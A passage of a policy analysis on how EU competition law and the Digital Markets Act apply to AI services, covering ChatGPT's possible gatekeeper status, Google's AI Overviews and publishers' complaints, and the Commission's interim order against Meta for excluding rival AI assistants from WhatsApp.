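Until then the Commission would have to investigate and prove that ChatGPT is an important gateway. OpenAI could point to Bing, which escaped designation although it met the thresholds. The Commission could answer with the TikTok judgment, in which rapid growth counted against the company. Advertising would also help the Commission's case, because it gives businesses another way to reach customers through ChatGPT. OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that businesses would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. Tech Policy Press wrote that a gatekeeper designation "no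 longer looks far-fetched", provided OpenAI meets the criteria.

ChatGPT might instead count as a virtual assistant, which the DMA defines as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. A chatbot that books a hotel through a partner's app probably fits this definition, but one that only answers questions does not. This category could cover ChatGPT's conversation function as well as its search function. But the DMA counts developers who connect their services to an assistant as its business users, and OpenAI publishes no EU user figure for the chatbot as a whole. At the time of the review, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

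ChatGPT's category under the DMA would affect its duties. As a search engine, it would have to share search data with its competitors, and nothing in the wording of Article 6(11) would prevent Google from asking for it. As a virtual assistant, it would have to give outside services the same access to its features as OpenAI's own services get. The consent rule for combining data would apply in both cases. If the Commission treated OpenAI as an emerging gatekeeper, it could impose the access duty for assistants but not the consent rule or the sharing of search data, because the DMA leaves those two out of the limited set of duties for emerging gatekeepers.

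### Models sold to developers

Companies also sell access to their foundation models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send requests to the model and receive its output. A developer who has built a product on one model may find it hard to switch, and the model's owner may sell a competing product. The DMA typically addresses problems like these, but none of the service categories it lists clearly covers the model itself.

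Cloud computing comes closest, since cloud companies often rent out models together with computing power. But the Commission has had difficulty designating cloud services. In 2023 the major providers told it that they did not meet the thresholds, and respondents to the review blamed the way the law defines business users and end users. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure anyway, on qualitative grounds. In a third investigation, it is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services.

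Designation would help AI developers that depend on these clouds, for example by making it easier to move their data. It would not necessarily cover OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known independent developers, which sell their models through their own APIs and rent computing power from other companies.

### The Commission's review and the regulators' joint paper

The Commission published its first review of the DMA on 28 April 2026. It had received over 450 contributions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, and had held a separate consultation on AI. Many respondents to that consultation wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules. Many others wanted new rules, such as a category for models and chatbots or a duty to share model parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). A smaller group, including the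 gatekeepers, advised caution.

The Commission sided mostly with the first group and proposed no amendment. It considers the thresholds correct, although some respondents thought three years too long for a market that changes as fast as AI. It left open the possibility of designating some AI services as virtual assistants, or of opening an investigation under Article 19 into whether to add AI to the list. Hirst (2026), in *AI chatbots, Google's AI overviews are on the radar*, reported that officials were considering a change to cover chatbots and new duties designed for them.

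The DMA High-Level Group, which brings together EU regulators for competition, data protection, consumer protection, telecoms and media, had been less sure that the existing text is clear enough. In its *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted on 11 December 2025, the group says that AI assistants, chatbots and models offered through APIs are becoming gateways to users, and calls for clarification of how far the DMA covers AI services. It also identifies data on how people interact with AI systems as key to competition, because gatekeepers collect a lot of it and do not share it. The group proposes closer cooperation between authorities but takes no position on a new category.

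### A new category or competition law

The 2023 paper *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* made an early case for listing certain AI software in the DMA. A later paper, *Integration of Generative AI in the Digital Markets Act*, accepts that the law already covers some AI offered by gatekeepers, but argues that this protection is limited unless AI has its own category. Open Future's *Our submission to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2025) also acknowledges that the law covers AI inside search engines, and asks for that coverage to be extended. The best evidence for these proposals is that the current coverage is uneven. Two companies can offer similar chatbots, but only the one that already owns a designated service has duties under the DMA.

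Opponents of listing AI as a service under the Act doubt that anyone could define the category. ICLE, an American think tank, told the Commission that AI is a collection of different technologies, so listing it as one service would be a mistake. That is a good argument against listing "AI", but a weaker one against listing chatbots above a certain size, or models sold to developers. The Commission's staff ask in their document for precision about which of these raises a problem.

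*Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’* (Peters, 2026) presents a study for CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. The study recommends dealing with any problems through existing competition law. Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's top competition official, raised a related objection in MLex's *AI platform market too new to class services as gatekeepers*, saying that the market is too young. Later changes in the market give his view some support, because a list of gatekeepers drawn up in 2023 might have left out companies that now matter.

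Adding a new category to the DMA would be slow. An Article 19 investigation can take 18 months, after which the Parliament and the member states must agree on an amendment. The DMA itself took almost two years from proposal to entry into force. Supporters of a new category usually reply that competition cases take too long, and Google Shopping did take seven years. But the Commission issued its interim order in the WhatsApp case six months after opening the investigation.

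Competition law is therefore the faster tool against new conduct by a dominant company, and the DMA is faster where an existing duty applies. Neither does much about a large AI developer that is not dominant and offers no listed service. A new DMA category would add most in such cases, although harm to competition is also hardest to show there so far.

Geradin's posts show that he supports regulating gateways in advance, but not whether he would add generative AI to the list.

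## AI features in Google Search and other dominant services

Google Search is a designated service under the DMA, and the Commission has treated Google as dominant in search since at least 2017, so both the DMA and Article 102 can apply to the AI answers in Google's results. Some critics say that showing these answers is self-preferencing, which means that Google treats its own service better than rival services. Publishers mainly object to the terms on which Google uses their articles, usually without paying, to write answers that may replace a visit to their sites. Another concern is that a dominant company may keep rival AI providers from reaching its users. The leading case on this involves Meta's WhatsApp.

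Geradin does not appear to have published anything on self-preferencing in Google Search or on AI answers, and Bania's post on generative AI and the media came ten months before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. Thomas Höppner, now their colleague, called the European launch of AI Overviews "a bold move" in a LinkedIn post quoted in AdExchanger's *AI Overviews Across The Atlantic; The Haters And The Generators*. About six months later, in September 2025, he left Hausfeld to join Geradin Partners as it opened German offices, according to The Global Legal Post's *Geradin Partners debuts in Germany with high-profile hires and new offices*. The London firm Preiskel acted for the publishers who complained in 2025. Geradin Partners has no publicly known role in the later publisher complaints or in the WhatsApp case.

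### The two legal tests for self-preferencing

The test under Article 102 comes from the Google Shopping case. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for displaying its own comparison shopping service prominently while demoting rival services, as Mondaq's *Self-preferencing and abuse of dominance* recounts. Google's service appeared in a box with pictures near the top of the results page. Rivals could appear only as plain links, which Google's algorithms often pushed to later pages.

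The Court of Justice upheld the fine on 10 September 2024, but it did not prohibit self-preferencing as such. An authority must show that the conduct departs from "competition on the merits", meaning competition through better products, prices or service, and that it can at least potentially exclude rivals. Several facts counted against Google: comparison sites got much of their traffic from its search engine, they could not effectively replace that traffic, and users mostly click on what they see first. The Court also refused to apply the stricter test for making a company share a facility that its rivals cannot do without, because the comparison sites already had access to Google's results and the dispute was about the conditions of that access.

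The DMA bans self-preferencing, as Tech Policy Press' *The high stakes behind the EU's €890M Google DMA fine* explains. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from third parties, and must apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. These duties apply whether or not the gatekeeper's conduct could exclude rivals.

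It applied this rule to Google Search on 23 July 2026 and imposed a fine of €460 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). (The rest of the €890 million was for Google's rules on its Play Store.) The decision covers nine Google services, including shopping, flights, hotels, translation and games. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, sets out the test the Commission used:

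1. Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine, or additional to it, and shows it in or next to the search results.
2. Third parties offer similar services that Google Search also ranks.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

The main difficulty for AI is the word "distinct". In the Commission's view, a box on the results page is a distinct service if people can use it to filter and compare offers before a purchase, or to do something unrelated to searching, such as translating a phrase. It is also distinct if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool of sources instead of searching websites in general. Google's sports results fall into this group because they rely mainly on data that Google licenses from particular companies. The solitaire game, which Google programmed itself, also falls into this group.

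### Whether a generated answer is a separate service

The July decision contains no finding on AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the European Commission said it would continue to discuss them. Officials confirmed in April that they were talking to Google about AI answers, as Hirst reported.

An ordinary AI Overview looks like part of search under the Commission's test. Google finds relevant pages in its index of the open web, and a version of its Gemini model summarises them, with links. Readers cannot filter offers or complete a task in the overview, and its sources are not limited to a closed pool. The Commission's classification of ChatGPT's search function under the Digital Services Act supports the same view. If an overview is a search result in another format, Google has no separate service to favour, so the self-preferencing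 claim fails at the first step, even if the overview fills the whole screen. Google would still have to rank other companies' pages fairly, but that doesn't help a publisher who objects to the summary itself.

The result could be different for shopping queries. An answer that compares running shoes by price, using data that shops send to Google, serves much the same purpose as the shopping box that the Commission has already found to be distinct. AI Mode also has a stronger case for being distinct than AI Overviews, because it is a separate conversational page where people can ask follow-up questions and get help with tasks beyond finding a website. Publishers might add that Google writes the generated text itself, just as it programs its games. That comparison is weak because a news summary, unlike a game such as solitaire, depends on websites.

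Even if AI Mode is a distinct service, another company must offer a similar one. ChatGPT and Perplexity clearly do, but a newspaper is closer to a supplier of the raw material. A finding that AI Mode is a separate service might therefore help Google's AI competitors more than it helps publishers.

Davies (2025), in *Innovation or Infringement?*, considers that adding generative AI to a dominant platform could amount to tying as well as self-preferencing under Article 102. Tying means making customers take a second product along with one in which the company is dominant. It also requires two products, but the usual test is whether customers want the second one on its own. Customers plainly do want AI assistants on their own, so an authority might find two products under Article 102 where the Commission saw only one service under the DMA. Davies adds that a dominant company can stay within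 the law, for example by letting competing AI services work with its platform.

Google's best defence is that AI answers improve its product. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) puts Google's share of the search market at about 90%, but also says competition between search engines and generative AI platforms has intensified. A search company that adds AI because its users are trying ChatGPT is doing what competition law is normally meant to encourage. That explains why Google shows AI answers, but not why publishers should have to supply the text for them.

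### How Google uses publishers' text

Google can use an article at several stages. It may train a model on the text, so that the model learns language and facts from it. When a user asks a question, Google's systems may also retrieve the article and give it to the model as a source, which is known as grounding. The model then writes an answer that can reproduce or paraphrase parts of the article. According to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), Google's AI Mode splits one question into several searches and combines the results into a single reply.

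Publishers had some technical controls from the start, but none of them separated AI answers from ordinary search:

- A site can use a file called robots.txt to block Google's crawler, the program that reads web pages for the index. Google then has little or nothing to show for the site in ordinary results either.
- A "nosnippet" tag keeps the text of a page out of AI Overviews, but it also removes the preview under the page's ordinary link, which makes people less likely to click.
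- Google-Extended, a setting for Google's AI products, covers training for Gemini but does not keep a page out of AI Overviews.

The European Publishers Council (2026), a group of large media companies, calls these tools "ineffective or coercive in practice". Google has since introduced an opt-out for AI features in search. In August 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with answers due on the 28th (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Officials asked whether publishers planned to use the opt-out and which commercial factors would influence their decision (The News International, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*).

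If one newspaper opts out of Google's AI summaries, Google can often write the same answer from a competitor's report, and the newspaper loses its link in the summary. An opt-out therefore gives real bargaining power only to a publisher with material that nobody else has, or to many publishers acting together. The headline of Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* is too strong, because a working opt-out would at least remove the threat of disappearing from search, and publishers cannot negotiate over a licence while that threat remains.

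### Evidence of lost traffic

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The European Publishers Council cites studies estimating that traffic falls by more than 30% for affected queries, and says that some publishers report that their click-through rates have dropped by over 50%. It also says that fewer than 5% of queries on conversational pages such as AI Mode lead to a click on a website. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, whose research is presented in ProMarket's *Google AI Overviews*, also conclude that AI Overviews reduce traffic to publishers.

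AI Overviews almost certainly reduce clicks to publishers' sites, but the size of the reduction is less certain. Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short text can answer, and people probably clicked less after such questions even before AI Overviews existed, so comparing results pages with and without a summary exaggerates the effect. The percentage drop in clicks for affected queries also doesn't show a publisher's total loss, which depends on how many of its readers arrive through those queries. Changes in total traffic don't isolate the effect either, because some readers have moved to chatbots or social media.

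Google has replied that claims of lost traffic often rest on incomplete data and that it sends "billions of clicks" to websites every day, as Search Engine Land's *Google faces EU antitrust complaint over AI Overviews* reported. The first point is fair, but the second proves little, since Google could send billions of clicks a day and still send far fewer than before.

Even a perfect measurement of lost visits would not decide the legal question, because a reader who gets a good answer without visiting a website has still benefited. Publishers must also show that the loss comes from exclusion or from terms that Google could impose only because it is dominant.

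### The publishers' complaints and the Commission's investigation

Independent publishers sent the Commission a complaint dated 30 June 2025 and asked for interim measures. In the complaint, which the British campaign group Foxglove (2026) has published, they draw directly on the Google Shopping case and accuse Google of "repeating the same breaches" by promoting its own AI Overviews and demoting publishers while exploiting their content. As discussed above, the comparison is open to challenge, because Google's shopping service competed with other shopping services, whereas it is debatable whether an overview is a service at all.

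The Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and on people who upload videos to YouTube when it uses their content for AI. It is also examining whether Google gives itself privileged access to that content, since YouTube's rules prohibit other AI developers from training models on its videos. Google responded that the case could hold back innovation in a market that was more competitive than ever.

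The European Publishers Council filed its own complaint on 10 February 2026 and also relied mainly on unfair terms. Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair trading conditions on its customers or suppliers. The Council argues that publishers cannot avoid dealing with Google and must give it content for AI free of charge to remain visible. It adds that applying the same terms to everybody does not make them fair. This argument is a sounder basis for the publishers' case than self-preferencing because it works whether a generated answer is a separate service or part of search.

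Its main difficulty is setting a price. For two decades, most publishers let Google index their pages for free because they got readers in return, so there is no established fee for an AI summary. The Council cites licences that other AI companies have signed with publishers. These are useful evidence, though they may also cover archives and training, or serve to avoid a lawsuit. Google has its own evidence from an experiment it published in early 2025. It removed European news from the results of a small share of users and found no change in its search advertising revenue. The Platform Law Blog covered the experiment in a post that LexBlog lists without an author. But the experiment concerned ordinary search results, and news may be worth more to an AI system that has to answer questions about current events.

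Copyright could strengthen the publishers' case. The Council argues that breaches of copyright law are a sign of unfair terms, and the Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about data protection in a 2023 case against Meta. On 3 November 2026 an adviser to the Court said that Gemini's use of publishers' articles to answer queries may breach copyright rules, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). The judges do not have to follow this opinion.

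The Commission has not announced a decision in the investigation, and complaints continue. Google launched its AI features in France only on 22 July 2026, and on 29 October five French groups representing magazines, trade titles and online news sites, among others, announced that they had also complained. Rijo notes that they published no traffic figures and did not name a specific treaty article.

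### Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp

The WhatsApp case concerns the WhatsApp Business API, a tool Meta offers companies for exchanging messages with customers. AI providers used it to let people chat with their assistants inside WhatsApp. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) named ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller assistants Luzia and Poke as examples.

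In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to prohibit general-purpose AI assistants from using the tool, giving existing providers until January 2026 to leave. Other businesses could stay, as could Meta AI, the assistant Meta had built into WhatsApp earlier in 2025. Meta AI is undoubtedly a separate service here, and it has competitors. WhatsApp is a designated service under the DMA, but the DMA offered no clear answer because its duty to open messaging apps benefits other messaging services and does not mention AI assistants.

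Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta AI. It widened the case to include the new terms and imposed interim measures in December 2025, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes. The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December and told Meta two months later that it also intended to impose interim measures, according to Kirkwood's *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (2026).

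In March 2026, Meta then offered to readmit rivals for a fee. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) reports that the Commission considered this equivalent in effect to the ban. That is plausible for a free assistant, which may exchange dozens of messages a day with each user and earn nothing from most of them. *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026) reports that Poke said it would accept "reasonable" charges but preferred a price per user to a fee per message.

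On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the final decision. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, as Steptoe explains. Poke announced its return to WhatsApp two days after the order.

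Meta has argued that chatbots strain a system it built for other purposes. It also says that WhatsApp is not a key channel for AI assistants, because people can find them in app stores, on websites and on their devices. This second argument is convincing for ChatGPT, which built its audience through its own website and app, but less so for small assistants that people use mainly by messaging them. Losing a few of these small assistants could leave the market to companies that are already large. Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The order remains in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

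### How quickly competition law can act

The Commission's order came less than eight months after Meta announced the ban. The DMA fixes duties in advance, but it can still take years to establish what they require. The DMA case on Google Search took 28 months from the opening of proceedings to the decision, more than twice the Commission's target, although the duty already applied. In March 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, was still telling the Commission that it had changed nothing since its first compliance report a year earlier, according to the Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026).

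The WhatsApp order is not typical of competition law either. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, it was only the second time the Commission had used interim measures under the current rules, after a 2019 case against the chipmaker Broadcom. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes this infrequent use mostly to a belief that the legal threshold is hard to meet. The order does not end the main investigation. Broadcom's case ended about a year after its interim order, when the company made binding commitments, but Meta may prefer to contest its case.

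The independent publishers asked for interim measures almost a year before the Meta order and had received none by then. Their request is harder to grant than one to protect rival assistants, which the Commission could do by restoring Meta's old terms. For publishers, it would have to switch off a feature that many people use or design a new opt-out, and it would need at least a provisional view on whether Google's terms are unfair. Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, reports that an interim order from Turkey's competition authority, dated 8 October 2026, lets news publishers leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in search. The order also requires Google to offer them non-discriminatory terms that reflect the value of their content.
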